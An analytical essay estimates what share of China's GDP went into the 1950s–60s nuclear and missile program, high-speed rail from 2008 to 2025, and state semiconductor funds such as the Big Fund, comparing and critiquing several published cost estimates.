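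By Barnett's totals, the cost was 0.7% of GNP ($2.5 billion ÷ $340 billion). His GNP figure came from a study that valued the yuan at $0.40. At that rate, $2.5 billion is 6.25 billion yuan, or 0.6% of GDP for 1957–1964, which official figures now put at 1,044 billion yuan. The table shows the other estimates as shares of GDP, calculated the same way. Estimates without stated dates are assumed to run from the decision in 1955 to the test in 1964, a period in which GDP totaled 1,238 billion yuan.

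| Estimate | Amount | What it covers | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $1 billion | Nuclear work through 1964, with Soviet grants | 0.2% |
| Chan | 2.8 billion yuan | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Barnett | $2.5 billion | Nuclear work, 1957–1964 | 0.6% |
| *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* | 10.7 billion yuan (1957 prices) | Nuclear work, years not stated | 0.9% |
| Halperin, annual reading | $6.8 billion | Nuclear work, 1957–1964 | 2% of GNP |

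The 0.9% figure depends on when the money was spent. If the 10.7 billion yuan was spent over 1955–1970 instead, it was only 0.4% of GDP. The 0.9% figure also compares a cost in 1957 prices with GDP in each year's prices, so it is slightly too low if prices rose after 1957.

The dollar estimates have a more serious weakness. Barnett called it "patently incorrect" to convert Chinese costs at the official exchange rate, and he never calculated the program's share of GNP. Doing so with his numbers would divide a program valued at American prices by an economy valued at Chinese prices. Chinese construction workers earned a small fraction of American wages, so the American price of a plant overstates what it took out of the Chinese economy. But inexperienced builders use more labor and material than the Americans did, as Smith found even in France, so the American price also leaves out some of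 what the plant required. These two errors at least partly offset each other, but nobody has measured either.

Barnett's estimate of peak spending, $470 million a year, was 1.1% of the GNP he used for 1964, or 0.8% of official GDP. If spending had stayed at that level through 1970, the nuclear program would also have taken about 0.6% of GDP over 1957–1970. A fair range for the nuclear work alone is therefore 0.2 to 0.9% of GDP a year. The upper half seems more likely, because Smith's estimate was a minimum and the low Chinese figure has no stated scope.

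Barnett preferred to measure the burden by what China could have bought instead. His $2.5 billion would have paid for 38 fertilizer plants like one India had just bought, together producing 14.4 million tons a year, more than four times China's output. He reckoned that this would have added 36 million tons of grain to a harvest of 160–190 million, a great loss for a country just out of a famine. But the comparison overstates what China gave up, because foreign suppliers wanted hard currency. China was spending about $140 million a year on machinery and plant from non-Communist countries. The nuclear program averaged more than $300 million a year, but much of that went on Chinese labor and materials that China could not have traded for a foreign factory. Barnett conceded that he had found no way to allow for this.

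### Missiles, the satellite and the plants inland

There is no comparable estimate for the missiles or the satellite, although they probably cost more than the bomb. The CIA's *Cost of the Program*, a declassified analysis from about 1965, predicted that producing warheads would cost China less than developing, deploying and maintaining even a crude delivery system. In August 1960, Chinese planners ranked missiles first in defense research and production, ahead of aircraft, missile submarines and radar, and a November 1961 plan again put missiles first.

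If missiles and the satellite cost as much as the nuclear work, the whole program cost 1.2 to 1.8% of GDP based on Barnett's estimate and the 10.7 billion yuan figure, or 0.4% based on Smith's estimate. The doubling is a guess, because the CIA compared delivery systems, including aircraft, with warhead production rather than with the entire nuclear effort. The CIA thought all military and related spending might be about 10% of GNP, which is a very high ceiling for the program's cost.

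The Third Front accounts allow a tighter check on costs in the later years. From 1965 to 1975, the Third Front provinces received 20.8 billion yuan for military industry and research, or 0.8% of GDP. This money also covered conventional weapons, so new nuclear and missile plants in the interior must have cost less. The figure excludes the cost of running existing plants.

It also shows why the two programs' shares can't simply be added together: investment in new inland nuclear plants belongs to both totals. Much of the nuclear industry was in the west from the start, and more of it moved inland in the 1960s. Bomb designers worked mainly in Beijing until about 1964. In March 1965 their academy moved its headquarters to a base in Qinghai, on the Tibetan plateau, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Farther south, workers dug the 816 plant into a mountain at Fuling, near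 Chongqing, where an accident killed at least 70 of them in December 1974.

### The shortage of experts

The CIA thought the weapons program strained China's supply of skilled people more than its finances. China had plenty of unskilled labor but very few people who could plan and direct research, and the program took the best of them.

The analysis cited a study of the staff that a nuclear effort like China's would need, and compared it with the number of scientists who had trained abroad and come home by mid-1965:

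| Field | Needed for the nuclear program | Returned from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 150 | 147 |
| Chemists | 325 | 313 |
| Metallurgists | 125 | 90 |

The program also needed about 1,200 engineers. China had probably assigned 300 to 1,000 scientists and engineers to nuclear work, and perhaps twice that counting the people who made materials for it. On these numbers, a fully staffed nuclear program would have needed nearly every foreign-trained physicist and chemist in the country, and missiles needed their own specialists. Chinese universities had produced some 800,000 graduates in science, engineering and medicine since 1949, but the CIA rated most of them poorly trained, and only a few hundred had done graduate work in the physical sciences in China.

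The leadership decided on the transfer of individual specialists. In January 1960 Deng Xiaoping, then the party's general secretary, approved a list of 105 senior and mid-level specialists to work on the bomb, according to Zhang Suochun's essay on the mathematician Qin Yuanxun. Qin, who had a Harvard doctorate, reported for duty on 1 May.

Civilian industry suffered considerably. Two of the country's largest steel mills had been crippled since the Soviet experts left, apparently because nobody in China could design and build large precision rolling mills. The shortage of engineers and good materials also held back the chemical industry, which limited the supply of fertilizer. Zhou Enlai told visitors in November 1964, a month after China's first nuclear test, that pursuing nuclear weapons had put an enormous burden on the economy.

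The CIA worried most about teaching, because a professor who moves to a weapons laboratory stops training new researchers. In the United States, about half of each year's new doctorates in science and engineering had to go into academic careers to staff the universities, and the agency thought China would need a higher proportion. It suggested that pushing the program so hard might leave China with fewer highly trained researchers in a few years than if it had kept its scientists teaching. Soon after this forecast, the Cultural Revolution closed the universities and did far more damage to Chinese education than the bomb program could have.

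### Why it succeeded

The usual explanation for the program's results is political priority. The party's guidelines of July 1958 called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, ahead of other projects. The leadership kept to this even during the famine. In the summer of 1961, officials from the defense industries proposed suspending the nuclear work and making conventional weapons instead. The research side replied that a half-finished program would be worthless. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the weapons program, sided with the researchers, Mao and Zhou agreed, and the work continued. One participant, Li Xuge, later recalled that the people who wanted to wait for the economy to recover had a reasonable case.

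The same leaders also gave the Third Front first priority, with much poorer results, so something other than priority must explain the difference.

Management explains part of the program's results. Nie left daily research to the scientists and in 1961 wrote this into a set of rules, the "Fourteen Articles on Scientific Work". *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* follows the political scientist Jacques Hymans in making Nie's respect for professional judgment central to its account. Its direct evidence for the rules is thin because it comes from Nie's own memoirs, which report that relations between the party and intellectuals had never been better. The technical decisions are more persuasive evidence. In April 1960 managers concentrated on enriching uranium because construction of the plutonium complex at Jiuquan was going slowly. The designers then chose an implosion bomb,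 which squeezes its core with explosives, over a simpler gun design that would have used more of the scarce uranium. They spent 1961 and 1962 on theory and the next two years on explosive tests and manufacture.

Third Front managers seldom faced a test as clear as whether a bomb detonates. The managers of a truck factory could miss their targets for fifteen years and still report progress.

Protection from Mao's political campaigns also helped, though it was uneven. In the 1957 Anti-Rightist Campaign, the authorities labeled 30% of Peking University's physics graduates as rightists and sent them to the countryside. Some of the program's staff were starving by the early 1960s. During the Cultural Revolution, zealots killed or persecuted several members of the program, and Nie had to intervene in person to stop the persecution in one department. The navy's submarine-launched missile program,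 which had weaker patrons, suffered more. This supports the protection argument, but submarine-launched missiles are also harder to build. The first bomb came two years before the Cultural Revolution started, so protection from it can help explain only the hydrogen bomb and the satellite.

### How much the Soviet Union contributed

Soviet officials claimed that their help had saved China at least 15 years. Nie was less generous, but wrote that the Soviet Union had given China many of the key technologies for making nuclear weapons, and that this had allowed substantial progress. According to Jiao and Sun, Soviet specialists worked on uranium mines, a fuel-rod factory and the nuclear test site. They also helped build China's first reactor, which started up in 1958.

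*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* infers that China did not depend on Soviet aid, relying on a study of the technology transfer by Liu Yanqiong and Liu Jifeng. The study found that the Soviets often delivered less than they had promised. For instance, the Soviets supervised construction of the heavy-water reactor but never handed over its original designs. Liu and Liu also concluded that after the Soviet break, China was still on course to test a bomb in 1964 or 1965.

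Finishing the bomb after the Soviets withdrew shows that China didn't need further help, but the earlier help may still have mattered. To show that China needed none of it, one would have to estimate when China could have tested a bomb with no Soviet help from 1955 on. Chinese accounts are inconsistent on this point. Jiao and Sun quote Nie on the key technologies and then, a few pages later, assert that China received no core technology from abroad.

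The hydrogen bomb is better evidence of Chinese ability. Soviet help had ended before serious design work on it began, and China still went from its first fission test to a hydrogen bomb faster than any other country had. But China also benefited from starting late. Liu Yudong (2019), who teaches at a Chinese military university, argues that the program gained by following others and avoiding the risks they had taken. Its scientists knew before they started that both kinds of bomb would work, and they learned the basic principles of the fission bomb from foreign publications.

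It seems most reasonable to credit the Soviet Union with a large part of the mines, plants and training, which took the longest to put in place, and China with most of the weapon design. Soviet help probably brought the first test forward by some years. Fifteen years is hard to believe, since it would mean that a country able to design a hydrogen bomb by 1967 could not have built a fission bomb before 1979 without that help.

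### The withdrawal and today's export controls

The Soviet withdrawal resembles the export controls on advanced chips in several ways. In both cases, a stronger power helped China learn a technology with military uses, then cut it off in stages, which gave the Chinese some warning. Both times, Beijing responded by narrowing its goals and spending more to do the work itself. Chinese writers often draw the parallel, and Jiao and Sun present the bomb as a lesson for fields including artificial intelligence.

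Comparing chips to the nuclear, missile and satellite program makes China's chances look better than they are. For the 1964 bomb, China needed about 15 kilograms of enriched uranium, whatever the price, and the physics had not changed since 1945. AI compute requires very large numbers of chips, at a cost the country can bear year after year, and rivals' chips keep getting better. The CIA saw an early version of this problem when it expected the move from research to production to be harder for China than for the United States or France, because China would have to build the supporting industries at the same time.

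In other respects China is better placed now. When Moscow withdrew its people and drawings in 1960, China had only a few hundred scientists who could replace them. Today's export controls mainly restrict machines and chips, and China keeps its engineers, who are now very numerous. China also had few other foreign suppliers in 1960, although from 1963 it bought at least 20 complete industrial plants from non-Communist countries.

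## How much of the economy went into high-speed rail, and with what result?

Several foreign suppliers competed for China's high-speed train orders, whereas the bomb program had only one foreign supplier, which left. From 2004 the Ministry of Railways bought train designs from Alstom, Bombardier, Kawasaki and Siemens, on condition that Chinese factories build most of the trains and learn how to make them. The ministry both ran and regulated almost all the country's public railways, so a foreign firm that disliked its terms had no other Chinese customer. *China's High-Speed Rail Development*, a World Bank study (Lawrence, Bullock and Liu, 2019), describes these wide powers as important both for bringing in the technology and for making it in China.

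Shanghai opened a magnetic levitation line to its airport in 2002. It worked, but it was expensive and its trains couldn't use ordinary track, so the government chose wheeled trains instead. Engineers tested track, power and signaling on two new stretches of line, over 500 km in all, which opened in 2003 and 2006. By April 2007 new trains were running at up to 250 km/h on older main lines, which they often had to share with freight. In 2008 the government set out to make China as self-sufficient as possible in the technology, and Chinese high-speed trains came to cost a third to a half as much as foreign ones. China probably still imports some parts. Lu Dadao, an economic geographer at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a fierce critic of the program, thinks these include wheels and track switches. His essay is translated in Pekingnology's *China massively overbuilt high-speed rail, says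 leading economic geographer* (2025).

Standard designs kept construction cheap. All lines built for 350 km/h have tracks five meters apart and, where the terrain allows, curves with a radius of at least seven kilometers. Contractors cast bridge beams in mobile factories that they move from one project to the next. Lawrence and colleagues put the average cost at 139 million yuan per kilometer for a 350 km/h line and 114 million for a 250 km/h line. Those costs are at least 40% lower than in Europe, even though many Chinese lines run largely on viaducts or through tunnels. One line can cost twice as much as another built for the same speed, depending on the terrain and the land.

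### The plans and the stimulus

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the first network plan in 2004. It called for 12,000 km of high-speed line by 2020, mainly to move long-distance passengers off the old tracks and make room for freight, which was growing by about 7.5% a year. A 2008 revision raised the target to 16,000 km, and another in 2016 raised it to 30,000 km by 2020 and 45,000 km by 2030. By 2016, the main purpose had become connecting more cities.

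After the Beijing–Tianjin line opened in August 2008, the high-speed network grew to 37,900 km by the end of 2020 and 50,400 km by the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's railway mileage tops 165,000 km* (2026). China therefore passed its 2030 target five years early. Lawrence and colleagues write that nobody can modify the government's rail plans once they are released. In practice, the government kept the lines it had listed and kept adding others.

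Having a list of approved lines mattered in late 2008, when the government wanted to spend quickly. Railway investment was already up 61.1% over the first ten months of the year (Zhao, *Rail investment up 61% in Jan-Oct*, 2008). In October the State Council approved a further 2 trillion yuan of railway investment up to 2020 (Construction Briefing, *China plans US$ 292 billion rail investment*, 2008). The 4 trillion yuan stimulus against the global financial crisis followed in November.

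Construction spending averaged 21 billion yuan a month from January to October. SCBIST's *China to Increase Rail Investment Bill to Over $100bn per Year* (2009) gives a full-year total of 337.5 billion, which leaves about 65 billion a month for November and December. The stimulus can't explain all of this jump, because railway spending can be concentrated at the end of the year. In 2012, when there was no such emergency, a fifth of the year's railway spending came in December.

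### The peak and the fall

The table shows railway fixed-asset investment in billions of yuan and as a share of GDP. This investment covers new lines, trains and upgrades on all railways, including those that carry freight.

| Year | Investment | Share of GDP | Year | Investment | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | about 414 | 1.3% | 2017 | about 800 | 0.9% |
| 2009 | over 700 | 2.0% | 2018 | about 800 | 0.9% |
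| 2010 | 837 | 2.0% | 2019 | about 800 | 0.8% |
| 2011 | 590 | 1.2% | 2020 | about 800 | 0.8% |
| 2012 | 631 | 1.2% | 2021 | 749 | 0.64% |
| 2013 | about 650 | 1.1% | 2022 | 711 | 0.58% |
| 2014 | at most 851 | at most 1.3% | 2023 | 765 | 0.59% |
| 2015 | at most 851 | at most 1.2% | 2024 | 851 | 0.63% |
| 2016 | about 800 | 1.1% | 2025 | 902 | 0.64% |

The 2021–2024 figures come from Li's *China's Rail Spending to Set Annual Record* (2025), and the 2025 figure comes from Xinhua. The 2010 figure is from Railway Gazette, and SteelOrbis' *Overall fixed asset investment in China's railways up 7% in 2012* (2013) gives the ministry's totals for 2011 and 2012. The 2013 figure is the ministry's target. The 2014 and 2015 entries are only upper limits, inferred from Li's statement that the 2024 total was a record. Chinascope's *China's Railway Investment Reaches Record High Despite Mounting Debt Concerns*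 puts most years from 2016 to 2020 just above 800 billion.

The peak of 2% depends on somewhat rougher numbers. MarketPublishers' *China Railway Transportation and Equipment Industry Report, 2009-2010* puts investment in 2009 at more than 700 billion yuan, up 69.1% on the year, which implies about 414 billion yuan in 2008 (700 ÷ 1.691). SCBIST's *China to Make Record Rail Investment in 2010* (2010) gives another common figure for 2009, 600 billion yuan. That is probably construction alone, because its stated growth rate fits the 337.5 billion yuan spent on construction in 2008. For 2010, 观研报告网's *2011-2015年铁路行业竞争格局与投资战略研究咨询报告*, a Chinese market-research prospectus, puts construction at 709.1 billion yuan. Without trains and upgrades, the share was about 1.7% in both 2009 and 2010.

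All railway investment peaked at about 2% of GDP and stayed near that level for two years. The choice of GDP figure makes little difference. With the first official estimate of 2010 GDP, in the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2010年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2011), the share for that year is 2.1%. Over 2008–2025, railway investment totalled roughly 13 trillion yuan, or just under 0.9% of GDP.

Investment then fell by 30% in one year. In February 2011 the railway minister, Liu Zhijun, lost his post in a corruption inquiry, and in July two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. By Lu's account, the authorities paused about 1 trillion yuan of projects that year. Spending stayed slow well into 2012. According to China Economic Review's *Annual rail spending hit 2012 target, ministry says*, the ministry had used less than half of that year's budget by the end of August, but then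 sped up enough to meet its annual target almost exactly.

Rail investment had fully recovered in yuan by 2024, but it never recovered as a share of GDP because the economy had more than tripled in the meantime. The record investment of 2025 was a smaller share of GDP than investment in any year from 2008 to 2020.

### High-speed lines, all railways and all transport

Lu gives a much larger share, 7–9% of GDP in the years around 2009, but it covers all transport investment, including roads, ports and airports. The range is consistent with Lu's total of nearly 3 trillion yuan a year, since 3 trillion was 8.5% of GDP in 2009 and 7.2% in 2010. Railways made up about a quarter of transport investment then and also in 2025. According to Shenzhen Government Online, officials expected transport investment to exceed 3.6 trillion yuan in 2025, which was 2.6% of GDP.

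Lu also says China invested 700 billion yuan in high-speed rail alone in 2009. This can't be right, because China spent roughly that much on all its railways that year, and later in the same essay Lu uses the same figure for total railway investment. His claim that high-speed rail took 850 billion yuan in some years looks like the same mistake, since total railway investment in 2010 was 837 billion.

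Lawrence and colleagues estimate that China invested about 2.5 trillion yuan from 2005 onward in the high-speed lines in service at the end of 2015. Even if all of that had been spent in 2008–2015, it would have been 0.6% of GDP for those years. The estimate leaves out money already spent on unfinished lines.

A second estimate multiplies the length of the network by the cost per kilometer. At 114 to 139 million yuan per kilometer, 50,400 km would have cost 5.7 to 7.0 trillion yuan, or 0.4 to 0.5% of GDP over 2008–2025. Lu, who warns that he has no primary data, gives higher costs for a 350 km/h line, at about 200 million yuan per kilometer on the eastern plains and 400 to 500 million in parts of the southwestern mountains. At 200 million throughout, the network would have cost 10 trillion yuan, or 0.7% of GDP. High-speed rail has therefore probably taken 0.4 to 0.7% of GDP a year, which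 is half to three-quarters of all railway investment. If its share of railway investment was the same at the peak, it may have taken 1 to 1.5% of GDP then.

### Who paid

Until 2004 the Ministry of Railways paid for new lines directly. Since then nearly every major line has had its own company. In 2013 the government split the ministry into a regulator and a state railway company, now called China State Railway Group, which took over the ministry's part in these companies.

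Suppose a line costs 10 billion yuan. The state railway and the provinces along the route set up a joint company and put in 5 billion as equity, with the provinces often contributing land instead of cash. The joint company borrows the other 5 billion, mostly from Chinese state lenders such as China Development Bank. But the state railway also raises part of its equity by selling bonds, so debt covers more than half the cost. If the state railway put in half the equity and borrowed all of it, debt would cover 75% of the cost.

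Once the line opens, a regional branch of the state railway usually runs the trains, keeps the ticket money and pays the joint company a charge for each kilometer a train travels. The joint company has to cover maintenance, interest and loan repayments out of these charges. When it can't, the branch may maintain the track for free, or the state railway may take over some of the loan payments. The losses of a weak line therefore end up in the state railway's accounts, where freight profits help to cover them.

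Those accounts now carry about 6 trillion yuan of debt. Lu cites 5.57 trillion for 2020 and 6 trillion for 2023, both from press and online reports, and suspects the 2023 figure is too low because he was told of 5 trillion as early as 2016. The 6 trillion must be the whole company's debt, although Lu calls it "HSR debt" in one place, because it is about what the entire high-speed network cost to build.

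By his figures, the debt equaled 6.6% of GDP in 2016, 5.4% in 2020 and 4.6% in 2023. It has grown more slowly than the economy, which helps explain how the state has carried it for so long. Private investors have played a small part. The insurer Ping An bought 14% of the Beijing–Shanghai line, and private capital holds a majority of the Hangzhou–Taizhou line.

### What the lines earn

The World Bank's averages for 2016 show how many passengers a line needs. On a 350 km/h line, a passenger paid 0.50 yuan per kilometer and running the train cost 0.23 yuan, which left 0.27. Each kilometer of line cost 2.3 million yuan a year to maintain. Interest took another 3.25 million in the first year and loan repayment 3.25 million more, for a total of 8.8 million:

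8,800,000 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 33 million passengers a year

On a 250 km/h line, passengers paid only 0.28 yuan per kilometer, leaving 0.09 yuan after the cost of the train. By the same calculation, such a line would need more than 80 million passengers to repay its loans on schedule. The line from Tokyo to Osaka carries about 95 million, but no European line carries more than 20 million, so very few 250 km/h lines anywhere could do so at those fares.

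Lawrence and colleagues compared these thresholds with actual 2016 traffic on 31 lines. The table shows how many lines had high enough ticket revenue.

| Costs covered by tickets | 300–350 km/h (15 lines) | 200–250 km/h (16 lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Trains and maintenance | 15 | 5 |
| Those costs and interest | 9 | 0 |
| Those costs, interest and loan repayment | 5 | 0 |

The World Bank found that all fifteen of the faster lines covered their running costs in 2016. Lu reports that only six lines in the country made any profit by 2023, and infers that the others, 80 to 85% of the network, don't cover their running costs. The World Bank's results contradict that inference, so the six are more likely the lines that also cover interest and other capital costs.

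A railway can lose money because its fares are low or because its trains are empty. Low fares on full trains leave the country no poorer, since passengers gain about as much as the railway loses, but money spent on empty trains is lost. China's high-speed lines had both problems. Lawrence and colleagues estimate a financial return of 9.7% on the faster lines and 0.2% on the slower ones, and they attribute 5.7 points of that gap to lower revenue per passenger and 3.8 to fewer passengers. Since 2016 the state railway has been able to set its own fares on most high-speed lines, and it raised them by 23% on the busy coastal route from Ningbo to Shenzhen.

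### Did China build too much?

Lawrence and colleagues estimate that the 2015 network earns an economic return of 8% a year. This is the discount rate at which a project's benefits to the whole country over its life equal its costs. They compare the actual network with a scenario in which China expanded its ordinary railways instead. The benefits, counted up to 2045, include time saved by passengers, savings on cars, buses and planes, and fewer road accidents.

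The financial return on the high-speed network depends heavily on its value after thirty years. With future sums discounted at 7% a year, the network loses 743 billion yuan by 2045, and savings on ordinary lines recover 468 billion of this. Only the value of a network still in use after thirty years, estimated at 1,570 billion yuan, turns the loss into a gain. A viaduct can plausibly last that long, but owners replace AI chips within a few years, so the chips would have to pay for themselves much faster.

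The World Bank is also not neutral, because it helped finance about 2,600 km of these lines and its study builds on a report by a Chinese railway design company. The new lines have certainly freed less room for freight on the old ones than planned in 2004. Planners expected 90% of passengers to leave the old lines, but the railway found it politically impossible to withdraw the old trains, which still carried half to two-thirds of passengers on the route from Beijing to Guangzhou.

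The best-known critics are Lu and Zhao Jian, an economist at Beijing Jiaotong University. Zhao has warned for years about the debt and argued that China should have built more ordinary railways, which can carry goods as well as people. Lu accepts high-speed lines between the largest cities but objects to the rest, especially short lines between mid-sized cities. Xiaogan North station, in Hubei, cost 120 million yuan and on most days serves just over a hundred passengers, which is fewer than the number of staff. Haitou station, on Hainan, stood unused for eight years because officials expected fewer than a hundred passengers a day.

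Lu's best example is a 77.5 km line between Jingmen and Jingzhou, two medium-sized cities that already had a railway and an expressway. It opened in December 2024, was designed for 350 km/h and has a stop in the middle. Lu estimates that it cost more than 20 billion yuan, or about 258 million yuan per kilometer. Based on the World Bank's 2016 averages, a line that expensive needs about 56 million passengers a year, or more than 150,000 a day, to cover its costs and repay its loans, and this one seems very unlikely to attract that many.

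Lu's numbers should be read with caution. He writes that the network had reached 18,000 km by 2012, while a Japanese embassy digest of press reports gives 9,356 km. He also judges branch lines by their own finances alone, although up to 30% of the traffic on the main lines starts or ends on a branch line. But these errors don't affect his argument about short lines, which rests on the size of the cities and the distance between them.

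Supporters reply that a railway is a public good and that much of its benefit doesn't show up in ticket revenue. They have a point about the early lines. Between 15 and 20% of high-speed passengers were making trips they wouldn't otherwise have made, and others switched from ordinary trains, which freed seats for people who had struggled to get tickets. Lu answers that losses can't keep growing forever, whatever the benefits. That is true, but it doesn't help decide which lines to build. The public-good argument is also weaker for a station with a hundred passengers a day, because so few people use it.

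The two sides are mostly talking about different lines. The World Bank evaluated lines open by the end of 2015, which included the trunk routes from Beijing to Shanghai and Guangzhou. Half of today's network opened after 2017, when most of the busiest routes already had a line. The early lines could therefore have an average return of 8% even if the later ones have a poor return.

In March 2022 the government issued stricter rules on railway planning, which Lu calls an "emergency brake". Investment dipped that year but had reached a record high by 2025. It rose another 2.6% in the first five months of 2026, according to the Henan government's *China's railway fixed-asset investment up 2.6 pct in first five months* (2026). China Daily reports a plan for about 60,000 km of high-speed line by 2030.

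## What have the national semiconductor funds spent, and what have they achieved?

Since 2014 the Chinese government has raised about 687 billion yuan for the Big Fund, the state fund that buys stakes in chip companies. That is less than China invested in railways in 2025 alone.

The fund grew out of a 2014 State Council guideline, which Tiffert (2023) treats as the start of China's current semiconductor policy. According to Ito (2022), the government also set up a leading group to direct the industry, supported similar provincial and city funds, made finance easier to get, and cut chip companies' taxes.

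### How the fund invests

Fortune (2024) reported that the Ministry of Finance holds the largest stake in the fund's third phase, whose other investors include state banks and investment firms with links to local governments. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China backs chipmakers as 'one team,' while Korean firms go it alone* describes a wider system in which the central government sets the strategy, state financial institutions make long-term loans, and local governments provide land, electricity and water.

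Unlike a grant, a shareholding can gain value and be sold to fund new investments. Suppose a fund buys a tenth of each of five start-ups for 1 billion yuan apiece, and four fail. If the fifth is eventually worth 50 billion, the fund can sell its stake for 5 billion and recover everything it invested. City News Service's *China Industrial Support Turns to Equity Investment From Cash Splash* argues that reinvesting money this way gives China a bigger advantage than the size of its subsidies. That may be true, but its main evidence is one very successful memory company, and a fund recovers its money only if its gains on such companies cover its losses on the others.

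A factory in Wuxi shows how the money comes together. In September 2026 the chipmaker Hua Hong announced a plant there for about 55,000 wafers a month (a wafer is the silicon disc on which chips are made). According to 陈 (2026), in *华虹宏力及子公司拟合计逾21亿美元增资无锡三期 建12英寸特色工艺晶圆产线*, the shareholders agreed to put in $4.17 billion:

| Shareholder | Amount | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| Hua Hong and a subsidiary | $2,127 million | 51% |
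| A Wuxi investment company | $834 million | 20% |
| A vehicle of the Big Fund's third phase | $625.5 million | 15% |
| A China Development Bank vehicle | $583.8 million | 14% |

Other investors therefore put in nearly six dollars for each dollar from the Big Fund, not counting any bank loans. If all three phases attracted outside money at that rate, their 687 billion yuan would lead to about 4.6 trillion yuan of total investment, though one deal is a poor basis for a national estimate.

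### From 687 billion yuan to a share of GDP

The total is 0.49% of China's 2025 GDP, but the government raised it over twelve years. GDP over 2014–2025 came to 1,240 trillion yuan, so the Big Fund averaged 0.055% of GDP a year. The table gives each phase separately, assuming that the fund spent the money from phases one and two evenly until the next phase began.

| Phase | Raised (billion yuan) | Years | Share of GDP a year |
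|---|---|---|---|
| One (2014) | 138.7 | 2014–2018 | 0.036% |
| Two (2019) | 204.2 | 2019–2023 | 0.036% |
| Three (2024) | 344.0 | 15 years, at 2025 GDP | 0.016% |

All About Industries' *China is investing significantly more money in its chip industry* reports that the government extended the term to 15 years for phase three. Phase three is a big escalation only if the fund spends quickly, though commentators tend to present it as one because it is about as large as the other two phases together. The money would be 0.049% of GDP a year if spent over five years, but a smaller annual share than in either earlier phase if spent over fifteen.

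The size of phase one is uncertain because three different figures are defensible. The fund raised 138.72 billion yuan, but Chinascope gives its registered capital as 98.72 billion, so investors probably supplied the other 40 billion on terms that did not count as registered capital. By September 2017, phase one had promised 100.3 billion yuan to 55 projects, according to I-Connect007's *Chinese Government Continues 'Big Fund' to Support Key Semiconductor Sectors in China*.

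The best figure for the fund's actual investment comes from *Taking Stock of China's Semiconductor Industry* (2021), by the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American industry's trade body. It puts the total by mid-2021 at $39 billion, or about 0.04% of GDP over those years. Some of that money paid for existing plants rather than new ones, as when the fund backed the Chinese packaging company JCET's purchase of STATS ChipPAC, a foreign rival.

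### Counting the rest of the state's support

Local funds may be as large as the national one. METI, Japan's economy ministry, put their combined budgets at about 333 billion yuan in 2017, when the Big Fund had raised 139 billion. In 2021, the Semiconductor Industry Association counted $25 billion in more than 15 local funds, about half of METI's figure. Both figures count announced money, so they probably differ because they include different funds. Cities and state-owned firms are still adding funds. TrendForce reported that Shenzhen launched a 10 billion yuan fund in July 2026, and *Chinese state-owned firms set up chip funds for long-term innovation* (Feng, 2026) describes a 5 billion yuan fund from the state insurer China Life.

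Published totals for all state support mix these kinds of money. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives a total of $73 billion for the national and local funds, but the $39 billion that the Big Fund had invested and the $25 billion from local funds add up to $64 billion. Using the $48 billion that the Big Fund had raised would give $73 billion. EIU (2024), a forecasting firm, later repeated the $73 billion as money that China had "invested".

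The estimates below are converted at 6.74 yuan to the dollar, METI's rate for 2017.

| Estimate | What it counts | Amount | Share of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | National and local funds, grants, equity and cheap loans to mid-2021 | over $123 billion | 0.13% |
| EIU | State-led investment from 2014 to early 2024 | over $150 billion | 0.1% |
| Congressional analysis | Government outlays to 2023, including announced money | $322 billion | 0.2% |

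The highest figure comes from a US congressional analysis cited in Opportimes' *Semiconductor industry* (2023). It includes $150 billion that the Big Fund was initially expected to channel into the industry. Phases one and two raised $48 billion, and using that amount instead cuts the total to about $220 billion, or 0.15% of GDP. The lower total still includes takeovers of foreign companies and purchases of foreign equipment.

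Tom's Hardware's *China spending 3.6 times more than the US on chipmaking subsidies* reports that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ranked South Korea second in support for chipmaking in 2014–2023, with $55 billion. American support must then have been at most $55 billion, and China's, at 3.6 times the American figure, no more than about $200 billion, or 0.14% of GDP.

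State support for chips therefore seems to be about 0.1 to 0.15% of GDP a year, two to three times the Big Fund alone. CSIS's *Red Ink* estimates that China spent at least 1.73% of GDP on industrial policy for all industries in 2019. The figure for chips could well be higher. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, points out that collecting policy announcements shows which tools the government uses but can't give even a rough total.

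Loans make state support hard to measure. If a state bank lends 10 billion yuan at 2% when a private bank would charge 5%, the company saves 300 million yuan a year. Counting the whole loan as support gives a figure 33 times as large as one year's saving. Share purchases raise the same problem, since the state still owns the shares. OECD's *Measuring distortions in international markets* estimated how much better the terms of loans and equity were than the market's. It found that 21 large chip companies around the world received more than $50 billion of government support in 2014–2018. Chinese firms got 86% of the below-market equity in that sample, according to TechNode (2019), and support for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, equaled more than 40% of its revenue.

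Including company spending raises the share much further. CXMT, a memory maker in Hefei, spent 185.2 billion yuan on research and new capacity in 2023–2025. That is about 62 billion yuan a year, slightly more than the Big Fund has raised in an average year since 2014. Zhitong Finance's *CINNO Research* (2026) reports about 800 billion yuan of investment across the industry in the first half of 2026, up 72% on a year earlier. That would be a little over 1% of mainland GDP, but the total includes Taiwan, home of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, so the mainland's own share must be well below 1%. Adding state support to company investment would also count some money twice, because companies spend the money that the state puts into them.

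### The 40% and 70% targets

China aimed to supply 40% of its own chips by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*, but it fell far short of both targets.

How far China missed its target depends on which chips count as Chinese. The market researcher IC Insights estimated that factories in China made 15.9% of the chips the country bought in 2020, measured by value. Many of those factories belonged to foreign companies such as Samsung and SK hynix, and Chinese-owned companies made only 5.9%. One could also count chips that Chinese firms design but have made abroad. That is reasonable if the aim is to profit from chips, but it is a bad measure of security because a foreign government can stop the factory from taking the order, as the United States did with Huawei's orders in 2020.

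World sales give a rough check for later years. CSIS put Chinese companies at about 4.5% of the global chip market, according to index.vn. For companies with 4.5% of world sales to meet 70% of China's demand, China would have to buy no more than 6.4% of the world's chips, even if they exported nothing. It buys several times that. (Chips that a company makes for its own products, as Huawei does, may not appear in such figures, but they could hardly close a gap this size.)

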